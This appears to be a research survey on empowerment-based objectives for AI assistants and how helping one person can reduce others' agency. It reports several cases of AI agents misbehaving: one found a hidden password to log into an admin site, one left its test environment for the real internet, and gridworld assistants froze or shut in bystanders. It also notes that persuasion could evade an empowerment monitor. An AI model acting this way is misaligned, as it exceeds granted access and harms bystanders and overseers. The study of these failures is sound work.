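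Drawing up the list of agents is itself difficult. Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often assume which parts of a system are agents. They roughly define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and they give an algorithm for finding agents in data under certain assumptions. This would help to distinguish a person from a thermostat that always follows the same rule, but the designer would still have to decide which agents' interests count.

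An AI's objective can easily leave out people who are absent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models did each other favours that sometimes harmed a team that wasn't there. With a penalty for this harm, the rate of harm among "trap" favours, which put the absent team at risk, fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5% instead of 77.5%). By contrast, automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes could help the agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do it.

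A model of how people act has to include what they know. If an AI changes someone's password, the account still exists, but its owner can't log in because they don't know the new password. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing method so that an AI can avoid some of these effects, but describes the general problem as unsolved.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining the other agents' values through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. An earlier method, from *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), needs no data about the other agent's goals. The AI uses its own learned values to estimate how good it would be to be in the other agent's position. It then averages this estimate with its usual value, using a weight called selfishness.

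Bussmann and colleagues tested this with a robot and a cat that shared a room and could injure each other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often but took longer to learn how to survive, because injuring the cat removes the only danger in the room. In a second test, a robot and a person collected nine batteries, and each further battery was worth less to whoever took it. The split was most equal when the robot gave both sides the same weight.

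Swapping places works only to the extent that the other agent shares the AI's rewards and abilities. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not be. In the Peanut kitchen, an AI without an allergy that imagined itself in the next cook's place would find one step of cleaning sufficient. The experiments also used a hand-built method for locating the other agent and included only one other agent at a time.

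### Wellbeing and the ability to choose

*Be Considerate* aims to protect both people's wellbeing and their agency, but an action can increase one while reducing the other. Suppose Dana can cook four dishes. A dinner Dana wants is worth 20 points and takes 5 points of effort to cook, so an open kitchen is worth 15 whichever dish Dana wants. If an assistant locked the kitchen and delivered pasta every evening, that would be worth 20 if Dana wants pasta and 0 otherwise.

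If Dana is certain to want pasta, the average version scores locking the kitchen higher than leaving it open, by 20 to 15. The options version scores locking lower, because it reduces the number of cooking skills Dana can start from four to none. If all four dishes are equally likely, the average version also scores locking lower, since the locked kitchen is then worth only 5. The average version scores locking higher only when the probability of pasta is above 75%.

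So the average version can protect either wellbeing or the ability to choose, depending on the probabilities it gives to people's possible goals. If those probabilities accurately forecast what people will want, the average measures how well off they are likely to be. The more predictable Dana's goals are, the less it protects Dana's ability to want something else. A designer who cares about that ability would have to give unlikely goals more weight than a forecast would.

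*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents options, or skills, as an alternative to value functions for representing how much agency people have. But a plain count of usable skills treats one Dana would never use as equal to one Dana uses daily, so the paper also gives a version that weights each usable skill by its value. When values are negative, as they are in gridworlds where each step subtracts a point, this version rewards the AI for blocking skills. A skill worth −5 adds −5 to the score while it is usable and 0 once the AI has blocked it. To avoid this, the designer has to shift the values so that they are all positive.

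Empowerment would need neither a list of skills nor values for them.

### When the AI changes what people want

In Dana's case, the designer set the probabilities in advance. If the assistant instead updates them from Dana's behaviour, it can influence them by changing that behaviour. Suppose it starts with all four dishes equally likely and delivers pasta every evening for a year, until Dana has lost interest in the others. The updated probability of pasta is close to 1, so the average version now favours locking the kitchen, and Dana might even agree with that choice.

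Mitelut and colleagues made a general argument of this kind in 2023 and again in *Position* (2024). They say an AI can be unsafe even if it deceives no one and acts in ways people would judge consistent with their intentions, because it can also change those intentions, and people lack biological and psychological mechanisms that would protect them from losing agency. An AI could therefore do what people want at every step and still leave them less able to direct their own lives. The 2023 version shows how this loss can occur in simple simulated environments where agents use temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

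Mitelut and colleagues propose treating people's long-term agency as a separate objective. Before acting, an AI would evaluate how an interaction is likely to affect what people can do later, instead of checking only whether they approve of it now. In 2023 they argued that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly make these evaluations. In the 2024 version they are more cautious about the objective, writing that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

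This suggests that the AI should not be able to raise its score under the reward in *Be Considerate* by narrowing what people want. One remedy is to score the end state by the goals people had, or might have had, before the AI influenced them. The locked kitchen is then still worth 5 after a year of pasta, because the original probabilities still apply. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that scores everything by old goals would keep protecting options nobody wants any more.

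The proposal is also harder to apply when people give up options on purpose. Someone who moves abroad or has a child can do less in some respects afterwards, and an AI that optimises for later agency might discourage both. The person could object, but if present intentions are not a reliable standard, the AI needs another way to tell a considered choice from the result of its own influence. If AI systems make the evaluations, people must also trust their forecasts of what people will be able to do, and want to do, years later.

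## Measuring how much people's own actions matter

Dana's assistant could protect Dana's ability to choose without knowing which dishes Dana likes. It would need to know what Dana can do in the kitchen and what each action leads to. It could then calculate Dana's empowerment, which measures how much Dana's actions determine what ends up on the table. A designer who adds a person's empowerment to an AI's reward doesn't need a list of goals or probabilities for what the person will want.

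As in the corridor, empowerment is the largest possible value of I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H is uncertainty in bits. A now stands for the person's actions and S for the later state. Information theorists call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel from actions to states.

### From two bits to none

Suppose a person has four actions, each leading to a different state. If the person picks them equally often, the uncertainty about the result is 2 bits. Anyone who knows the action also knows the result, so H(S | A) is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. Now an assistant changes the room so that two of the actions lead to one state and the other two lead to another. The uncertainty about the result is now at most 1 bit, so empowerment falls to 1 bit.

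| What the person's four actions do | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead to four different states | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Lead to two states, two actions each | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| All lead to the same state | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Lead to the intended state 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 bits |
| Lead to any of four states at random | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |

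An unreliable world can therefore reduce a person's empowerment more than a world with fewer options. But as *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) points out, empowerment can also be small when the outcome of every action is certain, if every action leads to the same outcome.

The answer also depends on whether people can react to what they see. Salge and colleagues distinguish open-loop empowerment, where the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, from closed-loop empowerment, where later actions can respond to what happens. Suppose a light shows which of two buttons will open a door, and the working button changes at random. Someone who must choose a button before seeing the light opens the door half the time whichever they choose, so their open-loop empowerment over the door is 0. Someone who can see the light before choosing can control whether the door opens, so their closed-loop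 empowerment over it is 1 bit. Most published calculations are open-loop because the mathematics is simpler.

### What people could do and what they actually do

Capacity describes the most influence anyone could have in the person's position. *Effective empowerment* is the same information computed for how the person actually behaves. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the capacity "potential empowerment" and illustrate the difference with hikers. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment walks down different trails on different occasions.

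The version most used for assistants comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*:

effective empowerment = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(person's action at step t; later state)

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and a larger γ makes that number larger on average. An assistant can estimate the measure by watching the person, whereas capacity also depends on what would happen after actions the person never takes.

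The drawback is that the score depends on how predictable a person's actions are. I(A; S) can never exceed H(A), the uncertainty about the action, so if an observer can predict exactly what someone will do in every state, that person's effective empowerment is 0, even if every door in the building is open. An assistant could also raise the score by making someone's behaviour more varied without giving them any new options.

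Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn without access to a simulator or to the other agent's set of actions. They call the other agent the leader and define three measures of its choice:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of different states that could result after n steps of the leader's usual behaviour.
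- **Entropic choice** is H(S), the uncertainty about the state after n steps.
- **Immediate choice** is the uncertainty about the leader's next action.

In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals effective empowerment because H(S | A) is 0. In a world with chance, entropic choice also includes variation that people's actions don't control. If every action leads to a random state, as in the last row of the table above, entropic choice is 2 bits and empowerment is 0.

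Entropic choice needs a correction when the helper is part of the state. Suppose the leader is equally likely to end up in either of two cells, which is 1 bit, while the helper wanders at random among four other cells, which is 2 bits. The uncertainty about the whole state is 3 bits, so the helper could triple its score by wandering about. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore subtract the helper's own variety:

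choice = H(S, helper's actions) − H(helper's actions)

The wandering helper now scores 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the same as if it had stood still. If it instead stands on a switch that lets the leader into two more cells, and the leader uses all four equally often, the score rises to 2 bits.

### How empowerment differs from reachability

In a deterministic world where nobody else acts, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so preserving a person's empowerment is nearly the same as preserving their options. The two differ when something other than the person's action decides the result, or when one option replaces another.

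Suppose a resident can walk into any of four rooms, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment over where to spend the day. An assistant then starts locking three randomly chosen rooms every morning. The resident still spends time in all four rooms, but their actions no longer affect which one they use on a given day, so their empowerment over that day's room is 0. Relative reachability shows no loss, because it is computed from the assistant's abilities and the assistant can enter every room. Even a reachability measure computed for the resident stays at 1 for each room if γ is 1 and time is unlimited, because each room will eventually be open. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* about access that other agents or outside forces provide. They use falls in effective empowerment to detect harm to bystanders that a reachability measure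 could miss.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure. An agent penalised for reducing empowerment below a baseline could replace the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase. Suppose four outcomes are possible before the swap and four after it, but one of the original four involves the sushi and one of the new four involves the vase. Empowerment is 2 bits both times, so the agent receives no penalty for destroying the sushi. Relative reachability compares the states one by one, so with five possible outcomes in all and γ at 1, it gives a penalty of 1/5 for the one that is lost.

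Krakovna and colleagues discussed the agent's own empowerment, but the example applies equally to a person's. They also expected an agent that maximises empowerment to interfere, for instance by stopping the sushi from being eaten, and did not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this.

### Assistants that clear the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested empowerment as an objective for helping people. Their assistant's reward is:

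reward = general reward + c × person's empowerment

The general reward covers goals such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors around a person. One door is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives no more empowerment than opening two.

Their first experiment simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks and trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each of the person's moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

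| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the person's goal. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but it took longer. Inferring the goal is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

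In the second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked site. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. It earned reward for landing at the site but couldn't see where the site was. One version also earned a bonus based on a quick substitute for empowerment. To compute it, the copilot simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Each participant played 50 episodes with each version, without knowing how the two differed. Landings succeeded 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

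The participants agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also reported more control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some commented that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their left and right control. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus increased landings, but weaker evidence that it increased players' influence. In simulations, the bonus also raised the landing rate from 5.9% to 9.7% for a pilot that never touched the controls and so had no influence to increase.

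When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a stable craft in the air can reach more positions than one on the ground.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar problem with their choice measures. They first trained a leader to fetch an apple, then froze its behaviour and trained a helper to maximise the leader's choice. In one gridworld, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch, and helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In another, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some helpers with a short horizon kept the leader from the apple by blocking the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer options inside. With a longer horizon and a high discount factor, the helper stayed out of the way. Helpers using the method from *AvE* opened the door only at a horizon of three steps, and at that horizon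 they also blocked the corridor.

Larger tests used immediate choice, which is the easiest to compute. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand beside an apple to collect it. A helper trained only on the leader's choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is because choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward changes only when it gets caught. In both games they calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, so the results don't show that a helper could estimate it by watching the leader.

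Myers and colleagues found a way to learn that estimate by training two networks. One scores how well a later state fits the present state and both agents' actions, and the other does the same without the person's action as an input. If knowing the person's action makes the later state easier to predict, the action had some influence. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores.

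They repeated the gridworld experiment with more blocks. With two blocks, the new method and *AvE* performed about equally. With more blocks, *AvE* did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and the new method did clearly better than both. They then tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant saw the kitchen as an image, and a model trained to imitate human players took the place of the person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

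| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | *AvE* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in a pot, then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. This gave the person's choice of pot more effect. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

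### Helping people write code

A language-model assistant can take decisions away from a person by writing too much. For example, a programmer might accept a long suggestion and then have to find and fix a wrong assumption in the middle of it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

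Their reasoning starts from an upper bound. The influence of the programmer's next token (a word or piece of a word) on the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If the token is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little empowerment, and the assistant may as well do it. For each position in a program, their method, Empower, finds the longest continuation that satisfies:

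−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η

Here p is a language model's estimate of the continuation's probability. The assistant then trains on that continuation. With η at 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4, the joint probability is 0.91 for the first three and 0.36 for all four, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

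The bound shows that a predictable token can't have much influence, but it doesn't show that an unpredictable token has much. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. Empower also accounts for only the next action, so it leaves out any effect the assistant has on what the programmer can do later.

Ellis and colleagues trained their models on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others, with a second language model simulating the programmer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the share of problems solved was more than twice as high with Empower as with the strongest alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to suggest 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random number, so short suggestions alone don't explain the result.

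In a double-blind study, 18 people each spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 with an untrained assistant whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens. η was 4 in this study, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
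| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

On these averages, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. People preferred the assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less at a time. This fits the theory, but the study can't separate the effect of empowerment from the effect of brevity. Nobody measured how much influence the participants had over the finished program.

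### Estimating a language model's own empowerment

The same mathematics can also measure an AI's own power, meaning its influence over its surroundings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, an estimator for agents that read and write text. EELMA turns each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compares predictions made with and without the action, as Myers and colleagues do.

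The conversion is needed because text can describe one state in many ways. Simple counting treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. When Song and colleagues paraphrased the observations in a gridworld, counting was off by 0.302 bits and EELMA by 0.048. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the errors were 0.438 and 0.127 bits.

Song and colleagues then compared estimated empowerment with task reward for four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. The two rose together on three of the four sites, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, but were unrelated on the shopping site. They suggest that the agents could navigate the shopping site well enough but failed at reasoning about prices.

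In two other cases, empowerment was high for the wrong reason. On the discussion site, one model left the test environment for the real internet in 40% of its runs, where it had many new pages to visit but made no progress on its tasks. In a customer-service test, τ-bench, empowerment rose with model size for airline tasks (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74) but fell for retail tasks. The smaller models had made up invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. This raised their empowerment because their actions determined what they saw next, even though they controlled only which error appeared.

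In another experiment, closer to the purpose of an impact measure, the researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the password on another page. GPT-4o found it and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (True average empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) A monitor could therefore flag an agent that is gaining access, without a list of forbidden actions. But Song and colleagues note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so an AI that influences others through persuasion could score low.

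### Too many options, and options nobody wants

People often give up options to get something they want, such as a child, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that maximises a family's empowerment might hinder them. The hovering copilot and the blocked corridor are smaller examples of the same problem. A designer can reduce it by giving empowerment a low weight or by penalising only losses that the AI causes. Effective empowerment also helps somewhat because it measures people's influence over the futures they actually pursue.

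More options can also be worth less than fewer. Song and colleagues observe that one strong job offer may help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Defenders of empowerment can reply that when nobody knows what a person will want, a wide choice is the best preparation. Myers and colleagues proved a version of this:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. A person with high effective empowerment is therefore guaranteed a certain average reward. The proof requires γ to be close to 1, every state to be reachable, and the person's possible goals to be spread evenly over all states.

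Ji and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a person who learns the rewards and then picks the best of several skills, but also show that it doesn't rank situations correctly. Suppose each outcome's payoff is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the person sees the payoffs before choosing.

| Situation | Empowerment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, each certain if chosen | 1 bit | 0.56 |
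| Three outcomes, each 80% likely if chosen and 10% likely under each other choice | 0.66 bits | 0.59 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment would pick the two certain outcomes, and the person would do slightly worse on average. The gap can be far larger when some outcomes matter more than others. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be as high as you like while the benefit of being able to choose is close to zero. For example, a heater with 1,000 distinguishable settings between 20 and 20.1 degrees gives its owner almost 10 bits of empowerment, but a heater with only "off" and "20 degrees" is much more useful in winter, even though it gives just 1 bit.

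This is the main reason to bring goals back in. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) does so by making a person's power depend on how many possible goals they can attain. But someone then has to specify the possible goals, which is part of the problem that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

### What counts as an action

Suppose a panel has four buttons, three that ring the same bell and one that opens a door. If the person presses each button equally often, effective empowerment is 0.81 bits. If the designer describes the bell buttons as a single action and the person uses the two remaining actions equally often, it is 1 bit, even though the panel is the same. Capacity is 1 bit under both descriptions because it is the maximum over how often the person takes each action, and opening the door half the time reaches that maximum however many bell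 buttons there are.

Duplicate actions don't raise capacity, but capacity still depends on which results count as different. If the bell buttons play three different notes, and the state includes the note, capacity rises to 2 bits. The invalid commands in the retail test raised empowerment in this way, by producing error messages whose differences didn't matter. EELMA's handling of paraphrases helps only when two texts mean the same thing. Two error messages can mean different things and be equally useless, and the designer has to judge what matters to people to exclude them.

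### Dependence on the assistant

Suppose Dana can cook two dishes, which gives Dana 1 bit of empowerment over dinner. An assistant that will cook any of 16 dishes on request raises this to 4 bits. After some years, Dana forgets how to cook. Dana still has 4 bits as long as the assistant obeys, but would have 0 without the assistant.

A score that counts only what Dana can do with the assistant's help does not reflect this loss. The designer could calculate a second score with the assistant switched off, which would fall from 1 bit to 0. But requiring that the second score never fall would also be too strict, since many people are happy to forget skills they no longer need. The designer would have to decide which abilities people should keep without the assistant.

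People's approval does not reliably show how much their own actions matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the Claude assistant gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes chose the more disempowering one. According to the paper, this could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, as well as a weakness of training on short-term preferences.

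Some tests focus more directly on the person's own ability. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes cases in which a student asks for guidance but not the answer. An assistant scores well if it gives useful help and leaves the last step to the student. The benchmark links such learning to empowerment, because what people understand affects what they can bring about later. An empowerment score would reflect this learning only if its horizon extended past the conversation, to a time when the student has to solve a problem alone.

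## When helping one person reduces another's options

The empowerment-increasing assistants described so far each served one person, and the researchers checked only whether that person was better off. In practice, assistants often affect other people too. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around a single user in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They describe cases where an assistant exposed one user's stored data to another, or made it possible to infer private facts about people who had never used it.

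Yang and colleagues study a different harm, the loss of influence. They use the term *bystander* for a person affected by an assistant that is serving someone else. In one of their examples, an assistant keeps booking the few good meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange anything. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend it or know that the team exists.

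### A loss against a reference assistant

Their measure compares the assistant with a *reference assistant* in the same place, with the same people. It uses the bystander's effective empowerment, the information that the bystander's actions carry about the later state:

E_B(s; π) = I(bystander's next H actions; state H steps later)

J_B(π) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × E_B(state at step t; π)

bystander disempowerment = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

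Here π is the assistant's policy, π_ref is the reference assistant's policy, and H is the number of steps to look ahead. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the difference is positive. Suppose the bystander has 2 bits at each of three steps with the reference assistant, but 2, 1 and 1 bits with the actual assistant. If γ is 0.9, the totals are 5.42 and 3.71, so the disempowerment is 1.71.

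Like an inaction baseline, the comparison leaves out changes that the assistant didn't cause.

### When trades add up to a net loss

An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has no reason to avoid an action that costs the bystander influence. Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which such actions lead to a net loss. They define the user's gain and the bystander's loss from an action a in state s as:

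g_U(s, a) = Q_U(s, a; π) − average of Q_U(s, a′; π_ref) over the reference assistant's actions a′

ℓ_B(s, a) = average of Q_B(s, a′; π_ref) over the reference assistant's actions a′ − Q_B(s, a; π)

These Q-values add up a person's present and future empowerment instead of rewards. An action is a *trade-off* if the user gains at least δ_U and the bystander loses at least δ_B, where both thresholds are above 0. The next quantity measures how much more often the assistant chooses trade-offs than the reference assistant would:

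η = sum over s of d(s) × max( p(s) − p_ref(s), 0 )

d(s) is the expected number of times the assistant visits state s, with later visits discounted. p(s) and p_ref(s) are the probabilities that the assistant and the reference assistant choose a trade-off there. If ε is the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does, the theorem is:

if η × δ_B > ε, then J_B(π) < J_B(π_ref)

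For example, when γ is 0.99, the discounted visits add up to 100. If the assistant chooses trade-offs 10% of the time in every state and the reference assistant would do so 4% of the time, η is 6. If the bystander loses at least 0.5 from each trade-off, the total loss is at least 3. The bystander ends up worse off unless the assistant's other actions benefit the bystander by 3 or more.

This reasoning works only if each loss is counted once. Q-values already include future empowerment, so it is easy to count the same loss at several steps. Suppose a random assistant would leave a bystander trapped, with 0 bits of empowerment, for ten steps. The real assistant frees the bystander at once but then takes up so much space that the bystander has 1 bit per step instead of the 2 that a random assistant would allow from there. The shortfall in future empowerment is 10 at the first step, 9 at the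 next and so on, for a total of 55. This total far exceeds the gain of 10 from being freed, even though the bystander is better off than with the random assistant.

The theorem applies even when the two people don't want conflicting things, but it doesn't show how often trade-offs arise. They are likely where the assistant controls a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

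### Disempower-Grid

To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. It extends the experiment in which Du and colleagues had an assistant free a person from heavy blocks. Each grid contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and bystander can't move boxes. Each takes the shortest route to a goal and earns 1 point for reaching it. A new goal then appears elsewhere.

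The November 2025 version of the paper describes four hand-designed examples, one for each level of assistant capability. In each example, an assistant maximised the user's empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | What happened in the example |
|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | The user gained less than when the assistant could also pull, but the bystander lost about as much |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | The assistant pushed a box across the hallway and left it there, shutting the bystander in |
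| Move any box, without having a body | The bystander lost influence although the assistant could not stand in anyone's way |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the second example, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back at any time, so a reachability measure computed for the assistant with γ = 1 would show no loss.

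Hand-picked examples can't show how common disempowerment is, so for the revised paper the researchers generated 100 five-by-five grid layouts for each level of capability. They trained assistants with two objectives, the user's empowerment and goal inference, which rewards the assistant for making the user more likely to reach their goal. They measured empowerment three steps ahead and used an assistant that acts at random as the reference. Each training run lasted 1.25 million steps, in episodes of 50 steps.

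Assistants disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's capability and objective. With 100 layouts per condition, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap this wide. The rate also differed greatly between objectives on the same layouts, so the layout alone doesn't determine whether the bystander loses influence.

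These rates don't estimate how often disempowerment would happen in ordinary rooms. The program that generated the layouts boxed the user in at the start and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's route. Moving boxes could therefore help the user a lot and block a path that had been clear for the bystander.

### Why freezing pays, and why capability can help

An assistant that infers the user's goal has more reason to freeze the bystander than one that maximizes the user's empowerment. Suppose the user is one step from their goal and can move in four directions or stay put, and there is a 50% chance that the bystander will enter the goal cell first and block them. Freezing the bystander raises the user's chance of reaching the goal on the next step from 50% to 100%. It raises the user's empowerment over their own position, with all five actions equally likely, only from 2.05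 to 2.32 bits, because the other four actions work either way.

An assistant that maximises empowerment still has some reason to freeze people, as the November example shows. During a four-step freeze, nothing the bystander tries can change where they will be three steps later, so their empowerment at the start of the freeze is 0.

More capable assistants did not always disempower the bystander more often. An assistant that can only push may have to free the user by pushing a box into the bystander's way, and may be unable to move it back. One that can move any box has more ways to free the user, including some that do not reduce the bystander's options. Extra abilities, such as freezing, can also create new trade-offs, so their effect depends on what the assistant is trying to achieve. Limiting what an AI can do is therefore an unreliable way to protect bystanders. In the hand-designed examples,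 removing the assistant's ability to pull reduced its help to the user but hardly reduced the harm to the bystander.

### Blocking someone and failing to free them

A bystander can have less influence than under the reference assistant because the assistant blocked their way, or because it left them stuck when the reference assistant would have freed them. A random assistant sometimes moves the right box by accident, while one that attends only to the user may never touch it.

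Suppose a bystander has 2 bits of empowerment in an open hallway and 1 bit once the assistant blocks it. A second bystander is boxed in from the start, with 0 bits, and would have 2 if someone moved the box, but the assistant ignores it. An assistant acting at random would leave the first bystander with 1.8 bits on average and the second with 0.3.

| Case | Loss against an idle assistant | Loss against a random assistant | Loss against one that keeps everyone free |
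|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant blocks the hallway | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Assistant leaves the bystander boxed in | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |

The choice of reference determines whether a user's assistant owes the bystander any help. If the reference is the idle assistant, only blocking counts as disempowerment, but under the third reference, leaving someone boxed in counts as twice as bad as blocking the hallway.

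The same choice arises when people ask whether someone has been harmed. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default action part of the question and offers no general method for choosing it. For a medical treatment, people usually take the default to be no treatment, so a treatment did not harm a patient who died but would have died without it. If the default is a better treatment that would have saved the patient, the same treatment counts as harmful.

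A random assistant is a reasonable reference in a small grid, where most random moves do little damage. It would be a poor reference for an assistant with access to a company's servers, because random commands could wreck everyone's work and make a careless assistant look considerate by comparison. Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but they warn that this takes time and isn't always possible.

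### Serving both people

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) reported extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another in a short abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. The November paper details one, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the two people's empowerment.

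The researchers made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the goals and a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box across it.

They then trained assistants with the joint objective on those 106 layouts. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the other 48%. (An appendix to the November version gives the counts as 51 with an increase and 55 without, which would reverse the two percentages.) Compared with a random assistant, the bystander's empowerment was only 2.08% higher in the layouts where it rose, and 0.59% lower in the others.

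Under the joint objective, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 layouts than with an assistant devoted to them alone, and the bystander earned significantly more. Yang and colleagues had expected the joint objective not to protect the bystander, but it mostly did. They question whether an assistant that gives up this much of its user's reward is still doing its job, though they also suggest that it may be better aligned with the values of society as a whole.

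Part of the user's loss may come from the objective's design. A sum rewards the assistant for making the bystander better off than before as well as for avoiding harm, so it can draw the assistant away from the user even when the bystander is in no danger. Penalizing only the bystander's losses would remove that incentive.

Adding the two scores with equal weights also allows the assistant to disempower someone. Suppose blocking the hallway frees the user, raising the user's empowerment from 0 to 2 bits but lowering the bystander's from 2 to 1. The sum rises from 2 to 3, so the assistant would leave the hallway open only if the bystander's weight were more than twice the user's. Heitzig and Potham instead give more weight to whoever has less power.

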